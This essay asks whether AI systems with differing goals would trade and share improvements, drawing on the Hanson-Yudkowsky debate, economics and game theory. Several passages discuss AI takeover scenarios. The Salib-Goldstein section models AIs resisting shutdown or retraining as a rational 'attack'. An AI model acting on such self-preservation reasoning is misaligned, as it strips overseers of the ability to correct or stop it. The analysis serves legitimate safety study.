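# Do AI systems need compatible long-run goals to share their improvements and form one economy?

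## What is the question, and where did it come from?

Forecasts of very rapid progress in artificial intelligence (AI) tend to describe either one system that improves itself until it far surpasses all others, or many systems that improve together by trading with one another. The second kind of forecast raises the question of whether the systems would need compatible long-run goals, or whether rivals with different goals would still trade, keep agreements and share their improvements.

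The question goes back to a blog debate in late 2008 between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their posts and their comments on each other's posts. "Foom" was their word for a sudden leap in an AI's ability.

In a post of 3 December 2008, "Permitted Possibilities and Locality", Yudkowsky described the path for AI that he thought Hanson considered most likely. In it, a large and varied population of AIs trade knowledge and even skills. Each AI is at or above human level in its own field, but none does everything humans do or is more competent overall than one person. The AIs, their human owners and the surrounding economy then go through a "collective FOOM of self-improvement", which no one system could carry out alone. The gains spread through a worldwide network of trading partners and suppliers. Growth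 compounds as it does now, but with a much shorter doubling time.

Yudkowsky offered this as a guess and warned that he might be criticizing a distortion of Hanson's view. He also noted that Hanson expected software copies of human brains to arrive before AI of this sort. The guess looks fair on the main point. Four days later, Hanson asked readers to imagine a large community of AI developers who mostly keep to common standards and share "content", meaning a system's many small modular features rather than its basic architecture. He wrote that if AIs improved mainly by accumulating more and better content, the whole AI sector might grow very quickly, but one project could hardly get far ahead of the others.

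Yudkowsky expected a local takeoff, meaning rapid growth in ability inside one system. In Hanson's summary of that view, a single AI could go from weak and unnoticed to strong enough to take over the world within a few weeks, largely through its own internal work. A collective takeoff spreads the growth over many systems that trade. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, explained the difference by whether improvements spread, since a small lead compounds when laggards cannot acquire them. Human ancestors, for example, pulled further and further ahead of chimpanzees because their genetic improvements never entered the chimpanzee gene pool. China, in contrast, was catching up with Australia. Its economy was growing at about 8 percent a year against Australia's 3, which Yudkowsky attributed to China cheaply importing knowledge that others had already produced.

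Much depends on whether AI systems share their improvements. In 2008, Yudkowsky doubted that they would, mainly because he thought AI designs differed too much for systems to exchange their contents. Goals played little part in that argument, though they had come up about two weeks earlier in the comments under a different post.

### Shared values as a reason to share

In his post of 16 November 2008, "Friendliness Factors", Hanson imagined several firms competing to make the next generation of a lawnmower or a cell phone, and listed factors that decide how far the best firm finishes ahead. The gap widens if, for example, a design's quality depends on a few crucial choices, and narrows if information leaks, firms share standards, or a web of suppliers gains when its customers win. One entry, "Sharing Deals", covers firms that own large stakes in each other, form a cooperative, "or just share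 values". Such firms may mind less if another of them wins. Hanson wrote that they can tolerate a wider gap but also share more information.

Yudkowsky's comment had its own entry on the subject, headed "Shared Values/Smooth Payoffs". He argued that competitors are more likely to share information the more they share each other's values and the less they think in terms of being first to some "Holy Grail". As an example, he said that Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, was more likely to share it with fellow scientists than AI projects with different values are to cooperate. Hanson later edited his list to include many of Yudkowsky's suggestions, so it is unclear which of them named shared values first.

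This is a claim about likelihood, not necessity. Neither man said in the exchange that competitors must share values before they will share anything. Shared values are part of one entry in a list of fifteen, which also includes information leaking without anyone's consent or passing between firms that merely own stock in one another. Yudkowsky's entry also combines shared values with smooth payoffs, though either can occur without the other. Two laboratories may want quite different futures and still face smooth payoffs, because each sells what it makes and a little more progress brings a little more income. Disagreement over which laboratory should win may be enough to make both hide their work, even if they agree about nearly everything else.

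The strong claim, that a collective takeoff requires shared goals, is hard to attribute to Yudkowsky. He comes nearest to it in a footnote to *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He wrote that a rational agency has no motive to sell a sufficiently powerful discovery to another agency "of differing goals", since it can get a larger share of the universe by keeping the discovery secret. But his example was a discovery that would let its owner take over within seconds, which he called too extreme to be plausible. The same report also describes an extremely global takeoff that doesn't depend on shared goals. In it, large AIs split into pieces with their own local goals, and they keep very few innovations secret because selling to many buyers is more profitable. The result has "a lot of trade and no global coordination".

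Yudkowsky's later writing leans further the same way, at least for very capable systems. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, his list of dangers last updated in May 2025, he considered 20 superintelligences with different utility functions (numerical rankings of outcomes). He expected them to cooperate with each other and leave humanity out.

### The scenario in 2026

Researchers at Google DeepMind have since developed a version of the collective picture, which they call "patchwork AGI" (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025, *Distributional AGI Safety*). They suggest that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do whatever tasks people routinely do, might first appear as a network of agents, none of them general on its own. To produce a financial report, for example, one agent takes the job and sends a second to find news and company filings. A third extracts the figures, a fourth runs code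 to analyze the trends, and the first assembles the result. The agents might coordinate through market competition or through deliberate cooperation in "tightly aligned collectives". Tomašev and colleagues say it is a key open problem which form arises in which situation.

Others have proposed similar ideas. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that the explosion will be "plural, social" rather than a single giant mind, and Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, list large collectives of agents as one of four possible routes to superintelligence. Such agents already exist, and Genewein and colleagues report that AI runs have translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. AI runs have also found and confirmed nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system and drafted patches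 for them, according to the same paper.

### Shared, compatible and opposed goals

A system's long-run goals are what it wants the distant future to be like. Hanson and Yudkowsky usually called these "values" or "motives". An agent can have a short-term task without having long-run goals, and plenty of trade requires only that. The interesting cases are those in which two systems both have long-run goals.

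Two systems share a goal when they rank outcomes the same way. They would share a goal if, for example, both wanted malaria gone and neither cared who got rid of it. But goals can sound identical without being shared. If two systems each want to own most of the world's computers, at most one of them can succeed.

Goals are compatible when they differ but every party still prefers some outcome to having no deal. Suppose one system wants as much forest as possible, another wants as many telescopes as possible, and both need the same 100 square kilometers of land. A fight would ruin 40 of the 100 and leave the winner with the other 60, so with even odds each can expect 30. That is their no-deal outcome, which is what each party gets without an agreement, whether it then works alone or fights. Splitting the land evenly gives each of them 50, and the extra 20 apiece is their gains from trade.

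When two parties have strictly opposed goals, any gain for one is an equal loss for the other, so they have nothing to negotiate. For example, two systems might care only about the water level in a lake, with one wanting it as high as possible and the other as low as possible. Such strict opposition is probably rare, because most rivals want resources, which conflict destroys, as Hanson pointed out in 2008. Both sides can therefore save something by agreeing.

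Whether two goals are compatible also depends on what each system could get without a deal. In the land example, if the forest system were strong enough to seize all 100 square kilometers without losing anything, no split could give it more than it would get without a deal. The two systems would then have nothing to bargain over, even though a bargain was easy before and neither goal has changed.

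Yudkowsky imagined an AI that does not care about human welfare and has just gained a decisive lead. He gave it a payoff of 10 for sharing its technology and trading, and 1,000 for taking over the universe. Hanson granted that an AI would fight if it saw itself in a total war, but he wanted an argument that AI, more than earlier technologies, would put anyone in a winner-take-all position in the first place. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how large a lead one system could get, and different goals cause harm only after a system has gained that lead.

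### Trade, shared improvements and one economy

"Cooperation" covers several things, and rivals might agree to some and refuse others. The least demanding is trade in goods and services. An AI can sell an hour of computing time or a finished translation without sharing its know-how.

Sharing an improvement means giving the recipient something that makes it more capable from then on, such as a training method or a piece of code. When many systems get better by using one another's discoveries, the result is pooled self-improvement, which the collective takeoff requires. Two parties can use the same design at once, so the giver does not lose the use of it. Yudkowsky compared the seller of an innovation in a global takeoff to the novelist Stephen King, who sells each novel to hundreds of thousands of readers and spends the proceeds on other people's books instead of keeping the novel to himself.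 The comparison is only partly apt, because a rival that buys a better training method, unlike a reader who buys a novel, may soon compete with the seller for the same land, chips or customers.

Here, "one economy" means a set of agents that trade under common rules of property and contract, so that improvements and prices spread among them. Agents can trade a lot without forming one economy. Two hostile states can swap grain for oil at a border post for decades with no court that both accept, while a better way of growing grain on one side never reaches the other. One economy also doesn't require everyone to be open. Firms in a single country guard secrets from each other, but the country still has one economy because the same law binds them all and most improvements eventually spread. So AI systems with different goals might trade freely but keep their best discoveries to themselves, or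 share discoveries within a few blocs that never merge.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Compatible goals guarantee that a good deal exists, but not that anyone will make it or keep it. The standard illustration is a game called the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two AI systems, A and B, each hold a discovery that would help the other. Each must decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to share its discovery (cooperate) or withhold it (defect). The numbers measure how good each result is for each system.

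| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A withholds** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B shares, A gets 3 by sharing and 5 by withholding. If B withholds, A gets 0 by sharing and 1 by withholding. Withholding is better for A whatever B does, and the same reasoning holds for B. So both withhold and get 1 each, when they could have gotten 3 each by sharing.

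By the definitions above, A and B have compatible goals, because each gets 3 if both share and only 1 if there is no deal. But each does better still if only the other shares. Shared goals would remove this problem. If both systems cared only about the total, each would value sharing by both at 6, sharing by one at 5, and sharing by neither at 2, so each would share no matter what it expected the other to do.

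Sharing does not always pose this dilemma. If selling an innovation to many buyers earns more than using it in secret, as in Yudkowsky's global takeoff, withholding it is no longer the best choice, and the dilemma disappears even if the parties' goals stay the same. The reasoning also assumes that A and B meet only once and that nothing can enforce their promises.

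## Do agents with different goals gain from trading with each other?

The prisoner's dilemma applies only if the two systems have something worth exchanging. Philosophers and economists have long argued that agents with different goals usually do, and that they can trade without sharing a purpose. They were writing about people, but little of their argument depends on the traders being human.

In *Of the obligation of promises*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), David Hume assumed that people are selfish, or generous only within narrow limits. He thought moralists and politicians could not change this and did not need to, because a person can learn to help someone he feels no kindness for. The helper foresees that the other will return the service in the hope of getting another like it.

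In *Of the Principle which gives Occasion to the Division of Labour*, a chapter of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith argued that a person in a civilized society needs help from far more people than they could befriend in a lifetime. So people get their dinner by appealing to the self-interest of the butcher, the brewer and the baker. Smith added that exchange makes different talents useful to one another. A mastiff's strength doesn't help a greyhound, because dogs don't trade, but a philosopher and a street porter can each buy what the other produces. He also thought that the philosopher and the porter were much alike as children and that their occupations made them different. If he was right, identical copies of one AI system could come to gain from trade after working in different jobs for a while.

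The strongest claim comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in the second volume of *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1976) that two parties are more likely to benefit from exchange the more their needs differ. As long as working together requires a common purpose, he wrote, people with different aims are enemies, since they may fight over the same means. Barter removed the need for a common purpose. The parties needed only rules about what belonged to whom and how it could change hands by consent. Neither had to approve of the other's plans, or even know them.

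Hayek disliked calling the market order an "economy". He argued that an economy, in the strict sense, is something like a household or a firm, which uses its means under one plan to serve one ranking of ends. He called the market order a "catallaxy" instead, from a Greek verb that meant both to exchange and to turn an enemy into a friend. The "one economy" of the AI forecasts is a catallaxy in Hayek's terms, because its members share rules but don't follow a single plan.

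### Comparative advantage

Differences in ability also create gains from trade, even when one party is better at everything. Suppose that in a day A can make 12 units of compute (computing power) or 6 robots, and B can make 4 units of compute or 4 robots. Either can also make a mix. They are working on unrelated projects, but each project needs one unit of compute for every robot, so its progress depends on how many of these pairs it has.

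Working alone, A spends a third of the day on compute and the rest on robots, which gives it 4 pairs. B splits its day evenly and gets 2. A can still gain from trading with B, even though A is better at making both things. In the time A takes to make one robot, it could have made 2 units of compute, while B gives up only 1 unit for each robot it makes. The two therefore make more pairs in total if B makes only robots.

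| | Compute made | Robots made | Pairs if alone | Pairs with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 6.67 | 2.67 | 4 | 4.33 |
| **B** | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2.33 |
| **Total** | 6.67 | 6.67 | 6 | 6.67 |

To reach the last column, A gives B 2.33 units of compute for 1.67 robots, a price of 1.4 units per robot. Any price between 1 and 2 leaves both better off. At a price of 1 the whole gain goes to A, and at 2 it goes to B.

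The calculation doesn't depend on what the projects are for. If A and B shared a goal and cared only about the total number of pairs, they would divide the work the same way and get the same 6.67, but they wouldn't have to haggle over the price.

Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a weak party's safety, though people sometimes think it does because a strong party will always want to trade with it. If A were a hundred times as productive, able to produce 1,200 units of compute or 600 robots a day, and B were unchanged, they would complete 402 pairs a day without trade and 402.67 with it. The gain is still two-thirds of a pair, but A completes 400 pairs by itself and would hardly notice. If A could seize B's power supply and use it to raise its own output by just 1 percent, it would gain 4 pairs a day, six times the most it could gain from trade. Comparative advantage gives B something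 to sell, but A may still gain more by taking B's property than by trading with B. The classical argument assumes that property rules already hold.

### Gains that come from the goals themselves

Two agents with equal abilities can still gain from trade if they want different things. For example, A and B split 100 units of water and 100 units of copper equally. A values each unit of water at 3 and each unit of copper at 1, and B values them the other way round, so each agent's share is worth 150 + 50 = 200 to it. If A then trades all its copper for all of B's water, each has 100 units of the good it values at 3, worth 300 to it, a 50% gain without any new production.

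Suppose B had the same tastes as A. The water and copper would be worth 400 in total however the two systems divided them, so any swap that helped one would hurt the other. The gain from trade in this example therefore comes entirely from the difference in goals. Having the same tastes would not give A and B a shared goal, because each would still want the water for itself.

Yang and Zhai (2025), in *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics*, take a different view. They argue that when AI agents serve people, the agents coordinate or conflict depending on whether those people's interests align. But in their examples of conflict, people compete because they want the same jobs, places in education or sought-after tickets. Someone who preferred to stay home wouldn't compete for the tickets, and might sell one to a person who wanted to go.

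Agents can also differ in patience. Economists describe this with a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much an agent values having something next period compared with having it now. Suppose A and B each own 100 units of energy this year and 100 next year. A's discount factor is 0.5, so it values its holdings at 100 + 50 = 150. B is more patient, with a discount factor of 0.9, so it values the same holdings at 100 + 90 = 190. Now suppose A agrees to give B its 100 units next year in exchange for 70 units now. A then has 170 units this year and none next year, which it values at 170. B has 30 units this year and 200 next year, which it values at 30 + 180 = 210, so both agents gain 20 from the trade.

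The gap widens quickly with time. A unit of energy ten years from now is worth about a thousandth of a unit today to A, and about a third of a unit to B. They can agree on any price in between, and B can buy A's share of the distant future for very little. So a system that cares mainly about this year and one that cares mainly about the next million years are unusually good trading partners, even if their goals otherwise have nothing in common. The impatient system gets most of what it wants, and the patient one ends up owning nearly everything that comes later. This trade depends on A handing over the energy years after it has spent the payment.

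All these examples assume that each agent's preferences are stable. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) surveyed mixed evidence on whether this is true of language models. In some experiments, the models made choices about goods, risk and timing much as the agents in economics textbooks do. Other work challenged the idea that they have stable preferences at all. Newer models have since replaced the ones in those experiments, so the findings may no longer hold. Stability matters because an agent whose patience varied from week to week might sell a claim on future goods at a low price, later buy it back at a higher one, and end up worse off from trading.

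### When no deal exists

Differences in skill, wealth or patience, however large, don't help two systems with strictly opposed goals, like the pair that cared only about the water level in a lake. Any exchange that would change the level is bad for one of them, and that one will refuse.

However, rivals who disagree completely about one thing usually care about something else too, and that can be enough for both to gain from a trade. In *Moral Trade*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2015) gave the example of two coworkers, Rebecca and Christopher. She plans to give $1,000 to a charity fighting a gun control bill, and he plans to give $1,000 to one supporting it. Because the two gifts would roughly cancel out and both coworkers also think well of Oxfam, both prefer to send the whole $2,000 there.

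The deal can still be worthwhile for both of them if they disagree considerably about the facts. Suppose each believes their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's. Rebecca would then think the two campaign gifts together do as much good as $500 given to her side alone. She should still take the deal if she thinks a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to her own campaign. The same reasoning applies to Christopher.

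Ord also described two people who each plan to spend an afternoon on a project of their own. They would get far more done together, but each thinks helping with the other's project is a little less worthwhile than working alone on their own. Suppose each values working alone at 10, teaming up on their own project at 18, and teaming up on the other's at 9. Neither will agree to join the other's project. But if they toss a coin to choose the project, each can expect 13.5 on average, so both should accept. If the same choice comes up every week, they can take turns. Ord's other solution is for the person whose project they choose to pay the other. Goals that seem incompatible when there are only two options may therefore be compatible if the parties can gamble, take turns or pay each other.

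In a deal of this kind, Rebecca has to believe that Christopher would otherwise have given to the gun control charity. If he never meant to, she has given up $1,000 of support for her side while he has given up nothing for his. Ord calls this a problem of "counterfactual trust". It is mostly absent from ordinary shopping, because there was very little chance that a greengrocer's customers would get the vegetables for free.

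### Goals about the whole world

Except for Ord's donors, the agents so far have cared only about what they themselves have. Hayek admitted that people in a market sometimes help achieve ends they would disapprove of if they knew about them. He thought they couldn't avoid this, since a seller doesn't know what buyers will do with the goods. But an AI system with goals for the whole world might know what buyers will do with its goods, and might object to it.

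In the compute and robots example, trade gave A and B an extra 0.33 pairs each. Suppose A dislikes B's project and counts every pair that B completes as a loss equal to half a pair of its own. B's extra 0.33 then costs A about 0.17, and A is still ahead. More generally, let *a* and *b* be the extra pairs that A and B get from the trade, and let *d*<sub>A</sub> and *d*<sub>B</sub> say how strongly each dislikes the other's progress compared with how much it values its own. Then

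- A gains if *a* > *d*<sub>A</sub> × *b*
- B gains if *b* > *d*<sub>B</sub> × *a*

Substituting the second condition into the first gives *a* > *d*<sub>A</sub> × *d*<sub>B</sub> × *a*, which can be true only if *d*<sub>A</sub> × *d*<sub>B</sub>, the product of the two dislikes, is less than 1. So some division of the gains suits both sides if and only if that product is less than 1.

Both agents can therefore gain from trade even when one is very hostile to the other's project. Suppose A dislikes B's project twice as much as it values its own (*d*<sub>A</sub> = 2), while B minds A's project only mildly (*d*<sub>B</sub> = 0.25). An equal division of the extra pairs would leave A worse off, because A would gain 0.33 and count B's gain as a loss of 0.67. But if A takes 0.5 of the extra pairs and B takes 0.17, A is ahead by about 0.17 and B by about 0.04. The more hostile party gets the larger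 share in this kind of bargain, so a system might benefit from exaggerating its hostility.

When both dislikes are above 1, the two agents would rather both shrink than both grow. *Other-Regarding Preferences in General Equilibrium* (Dufwenberg, Heidhues and colleagues, 2009) describes such a case, called a "Hateful Society", in which two identical agents each have a satisfaction equal to their own enjoyment of goods minus twice the other's. If they share the goods equally, each one's satisfaction is below zero, so both would prefer to leave everything unused.

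### What the first welfare theorem assumes

The formal version of the classical case is the first welfare theorem. It holds that under certain conditions a competitive market reaches an outcome that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no change could make one agent better off without making another worse off. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, lists the conditions:

- Markets are complete, so that everything agents care about has a price or an assigned owner.
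- Agents have well-defined preferences and take prices as given, with none large enough to move them.
- However much an agent has, some slightly different bundle of goods would suit it better. Economists call this local nonsatiation.
- Nobody's activity affects anyone else except through prices.

The conditions don't require a common purpose, so the agents may want very different things, as long as each cares only about its own bundle. But a goal about the whole world violates the last condition. If B's project bothers A, it affects A directly, and B's costs don't reflect that effect.

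One of Ord's characters, a vegetarian named Victoria, wants other people to eat less meat, and Ord points out that she could pay them to stop eating it. If everyone could buy and sell such changes in behavior, the changes would have a market price. Ord notes that there are almost no arrangements for trades of this sort.

Dufwenberg and colleagues found that without that price, the first welfare theorem generally fails, but the trading may stay the same. Their result applies to agents who always want more for themselves and whose ranking of their own possible purchases doesn't depend on what others have. Such an agent may hate its neighbor's wealth, but it still prefers two robots to one. They proved that a market of these agents settles on the same prices and purchases as a market of agents who care only about themselves, so an observer couldn't tell the spiteful agents from the indifferent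 ones by their trading alone.

One small trader can't change what anyone else gets by refusing to trade. Suppose B needs compute for a project that A dislikes. If A and B are the only traders, A can slow the project by refusing to sell. If B has a thousand other suppliers who charge the same price, A loses its share of the gains by refusing, without affecting B. So A sells, and so do the other suppliers who dislike the project. It goes ahead at full speed even if every one of them would have preferred to stop it. Hostile goals should therefore interfere with trade much more among a few very large AI systems than among millions of small ones.

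Hostility matters again when agents can act as a group. The thousand suppliers could agree on an embargo, for instance. Dufwenberg and colleagues mention a firm in which many small shareholders together hold more than half the shares and one big shareholder holds the rest. If the small shareholders envy the big one, they might vote to reduce the firm's profits, which matter very little to them and a great deal to the big shareholder.

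The theorem can also fail when agents wish each other well. In another of the paper's examples, two agents own one unit of a good each and a third owns nothing. Each owner cares only about the others, and values a unit at 1 in the other owner's hands and at two-thirds in the third agent's. Neither gives to the third agent, because each would rather give to the other owner. Yet if both gave their units to the third agent, each would value the result at 1.33 instead of 1. The two owners need a binding agreement to reach that outcome.

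Dufwenberg and colleagues also identify a condition, social monotonicity, that rules out the Hateful Society. It holds if any increase in total resources could be divided so that everyone is better off. For two agents who dislike each other's progress, this is equivalent to the earlier test that the two dislikes multiply to less than 1. When the condition holds, a market can reach any efficient outcome if somebody first redistributes wealth in the right way. Without that redistribution, the market may still produce an outcome that everyone would like to change.

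AI agents can make the other conditions harder to meet too. Perrier points out that an AI acting as a person's delegate may pursue an objective that differs from what is good for that person. Two delegates could then strike a bargain that serves both of their objectives but benefits neither of the people they represent. Hadfield and Koh expect AI shoppers to make markets more like the textbook version in one respect, by checking prices and doing research with very little effort. They also expect AI shoppers to misjudge what people want. In a large market, these mistakes cancel out if they are independent and not biased in one direction. But if many shoppers err in the same direction, they distort the prices that everyone else relies on.

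A model by Ely and Szentes (2023), which Hadfield and Koh describe, shows how far the theorem can fail even without hostility. Machines in the model can make either goods for humans or copies of themselves. Some "mutant" machines copy themselves faster than the rest, and nobody can reliably tell which ones they are. In every stable outcome, the mutants take over, all economic activity consists of AI producing more AI, and human consumption falls to zero, even though the markets keep working.

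### Two farmers

Trade requires compatible goals, but not shared ones. Agents with different goals often have more to offer each other than agents who want the same things. Even when agents dislike each other's plans, a deal that both would accept usually exists, unless the dislike is strong on both sides. The agents may still fail to make that deal.

Hume described a case in which two people would both gain from a trade but fail to make it. One farmer's corn is ripe today and another's will be ripe tomorrow. Both would profit if they worked together on the first field and then on the second, but they feel no kindness for each other, and each knows it. The second farmer expects no help tomorrow even if he helps today, so he doesn't help. The first treats him the same way, and both lose their harvests. Secure ownership of their land and freedom to sell what they have don't solve the problem,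 because nobody can hand over tomorrow's work today. The farmers' goals are already compatible, but the second has no reason to believe that the first will return his help.

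## What makes agents keep agreements when they do not share goals?

In Hume's example, two farmers lose their harvests because neither expects the other to return a favor. Yet people keep agreements every day with strangers and others they care little about. In December 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about why. Their answers matter for AI systems because these may have none of the feelings that make people keep their word.

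### Honor or institutions

In "Wrapping Up", a post of 7 December, Hanson argued that the feelings that bond people in pairs and groups are of little use on the scale of a modern economy. People cooperate on that scale anyway, he wrote, because they dislike risk, their values conflict mainly over resources that fighting would destroy, and they have the intelligence and institutions to enforce deals that benefit both sides.

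Yudkowsky replied in a comment that people keep their word to trading partners because evolution gave them a sense of honor and an internalized group morality, not because they calculate what would benefit them. If people were "really genuinely selfish", he wrote, the economy would fall apart or have to spend vastly more on policing itself. He pointed to Zimbabwe and other failed states, where police routinely stopped buses to collect bribes from passengers. He added that truly selfish police would shoot the passengers and loot their bodies, sparing only those who might pay more bribes later.

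Hanson answered that most economists would disagree. Selfish people would need to spend more on local coordination, which evolved feelings now help with, but large-scale coordination would be as easy as it is today. Two days later, in *Are AIs Homo Economicus?*, he wrote that selfish creatures might spend "somewhat greater" but "not vastly greater" amounts on policing, and that a global economy could survive just fine. He added that economists usually can't tell whether the agents in their models are humans or AIs, since the simplest models already assume selfish agents who make no mistakes.

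Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky estimated the cost of policing. Hanson also lists perfect enforcement of every deal among economists' usual assumptions, though he said they drop it when they have reason to. Enforcement was the point the two were arguing about. Yudkowsky's bus example is a difficulty for Hanson because the robbers in it are the police. A court is useful only if its judges and officers do their jobs, and if honor doesn't make them, someone has to watch them too.

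The two were closer on AI than this suggests. In a comment on Hanson's second post, Yudkowsky said he had meant selfish beings with limited attention, who can't watch everyone who might betray them. He thought an AI that could monitor all its investments at once and inspect its advisers' source code would have far less trouble. In his view, AIs were more like the agents of economic theory than humans are, and he feared they would coordinate too easily, at humanity's expense. Hanson also suggested that AIs might reveal the insides of their minds to prove they were honest or committed. Both men therefore expected AIs with no sense of honor to cooperate on a large scale, though Hanson thought they would still depend on institutions to do it.

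### Repeated dealings

Even the ruthless police in Yudkowsky's example spare a passenger who may pay again. Game theory gives an exact condition under which the prospect of future dealings is enough to make a selfish agent keep an agreement.

Suppose A and B play the earlier prisoner's dilemma every month, with 3 each if both share, 1 each if both withhold, and 5 and 0 if only one shares. Each follows a simple rule, which is to share until the other withholds and then withhold forever. Let δ be the monthly discount factor. If B follows the rule, A can expect

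- from always sharing: 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)
- from withholding now: 5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both by (1 − δ) shows that sharing is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, which gives

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

If A cheats, it gains 2 this month and loses 2 in every later month. If it values each month at least half as much as the month before, the total loss is at least as large as the gain. This is true whatever A and B want the payoffs for, so two systems with quite different long-run goals can keep this agreement as easily as two with similar goals, if both are patient enough.

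The discount factor has to include the chance that the dealings continue. If A values next month at 0.9 of this month but sees only an even chance of dealing with B again, its effective discount factor is 0.45, which is too low to keep it from cheating. A known final month is worse, because neither agent has anything to lose by withholding in that month, so both will. They then have nothing to lose by withholding in the month before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month.

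B also has to notice the cheating. If A can withhold for *k* months before B finds out, A collects 5 each month, and the condition becomes δ<sup>k</sup> ≥ 0.5. For a delay of ten months, δ must be at least 0.93. Slow detection is a serious problem for agreements to share discoveries, because B may not know that A has made one.

Finally, B has to be able to punish A after a theft. Suppose A uses its first theft to take control of B's computers and can then take B's discoveries forever. A now gets 5 every month instead of 3, so honesty is not the better choice, however patient A is.

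Even when the condition holds, cooperation is only one possible outcome. If A expects B always to withhold, A does best to withhold as well. Suppose each agent either follows the rule or always withholds, and A is unsure which B will do. A does better by following the rule if it believes the probability that B follows it is at least (1 − δ)/(3δ − 1).

| Discount factor | How likely A must think it is that B follows the rule |
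|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% |
| 0.6 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 6% |

At the threshold of 0.5, A would have to be certain that B will cooperate, but at 0.9 a small chance of that is enough to make cooperation worth trying.

### What people do in experiments

Experimenters can simulate an endless game by letting chance decide after each round whether there will be another. The probability of another round then serves as the discount factor. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó compared prisoner's dilemmas run this way with games of a fixed length. The prospect of future rounds significantly reduced cheating, and its effect closely matched the theory's predictions.

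In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette studied how behavior changes with experience. When the payoffs and the chance of another round were too low for cooperation to be an equilibrium (a pattern of play in which nobody gains by changing only their own behavior), cooperation declined as participants gained experience and settled at a low level, as it does when people play single rounds.

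Dal Bó and Fréchette (2018), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, combined data from many such experiments. They found that people are more likely to cooperate when cooperation can be an equilibrium, but that this doesn't guarantee they will. The table above suggests one reason, since just over the threshold a player needs to be almost sure that the other will cooperate.

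These results favor Hanson on one point, because honor alone was not enough to sustain cooperation. Participants presumably had much the same sense of honor in every version of the game, yet cooperation collapsed when the incentives were too weak. But a laboratory game has an experimenter who reliably pays out what the rules promise, so it can't settle whether selfish people could run honest courts.

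### Dealing with strangers

In a large economy, most pairs of people will never deal with each other twice. Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, surveyed models of this situation and stressed that cooperation depends on who meets whom, what they know about each other, and which rewards and punishments are feasible. Someone who cheats a person they never meet again may still suffer if other people hear about it.

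The earlier calculation can be extended to a case where A meets a new partner every month and, whenever it cheats, all its future partners find out and withhold from it with probability *q*. Cheating still gains A 2 at once, but A then loses 2 a month only with probability *q*, so it stays honest if δ is at least 1/(1 + *q*). This threshold is 0.5, as before, if news of cheating always spreads, and 0.91 if it spreads one time in ten. An AI system that could easily come back under a new name would have a *q* close to zero.

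In *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, a podcast interview with a law professor, Filan argued that much of what people credit to law is due to reputation. Filan's phone had been stolen in Britain, and going back to pursue the matter would have cost more than the phone. Many purchases are also worth less than a lawsuit would cost, but a customer can tell everyone about an airline that took the money and provided no flight.

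Salib agreed that the economy would work much worse without reputation, but said that systems based on reputation alone tend to be small, tight communities where the same people repeatedly make small deals. When someone buys a $6,000 home battery from an unfamiliar merchant on Amazon, he said, the merchant's ratings help, but so does knowing that the buyer can sue if the battery never arrives. He also thought that reputation depends on law. Even a company with a good name would struggle to do business if anyone with its bank passwords could legally empty its accounts. AI systems are in roughly that position today, because whatever an AI earns belongs to its owner.

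### Salib and Goldstein's model

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose giving capable AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Their reason is human safety, not the welfare of the AIs. They assume that the AIs' goals partly conflict with human goals and look for rules under which both sides would still choose peace.

Under current law, an AI is its developer's property. A developer gains by shutting down or retraining an AI whose goals differ from the developer's, and the police and courts would support the developer. The AI can foresee this. Threatening to punish it for resisting has little effect because it already expects to lose everything. Each side can leave the other alone or "attack", which for humans means shutting the AI down or changing its goals.

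| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs get 5,000, humans get 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | AIs get 0, humans get 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack. The numbers are illustrative, but they depend on the assumptions that war destroys resources, that whoever strikes first has the advantage, and that neither side is so strong that it has nothing to fear. Salib and Goldstein therefore limit the model to AIs of roughly human-level power, with a wide margin on either side. Weaker systems couldn't threaten anyone, and much stronger ones might win with little risk or loss.

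Giving AIs a right not to be shut down would be an obvious remedy, but a fragile one. In the model, this right moves 1,500 from humans to AIs when humans exploit AIs that obey. Humans then get 3,500 and AIs 1,500, so AIs do better by obeying than by fighting for 1,000, and humans do better than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AIs alone. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give up at least 1,000 to keep the AIs obedient, leaving themselves less than 3,000. Humans also lose whatever the right gives AIs, so AIs have reason to doubt that humans will keep honoring it.

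Enforceable contracts benefit both sides. Salib and Goldstein model a single sale using the same payoffs as the monthly game between A and B. Without a court, both parties cheat. If there is a court and only one party cheats, the other sues for compensation, and each ends up with 2 after legal costs. Each party now does better by keeping the agreement, because it gets 3 instead of 2 if the other performs and 2 instead of 1 if the other cheats. This holds even if the parties are impatient or never meet again. Property rights let an AI keep what it earns, and the right to sue for damage stops others from extorting its earnings by threatening to destroy the AI.

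### Why the trades are small and repeated

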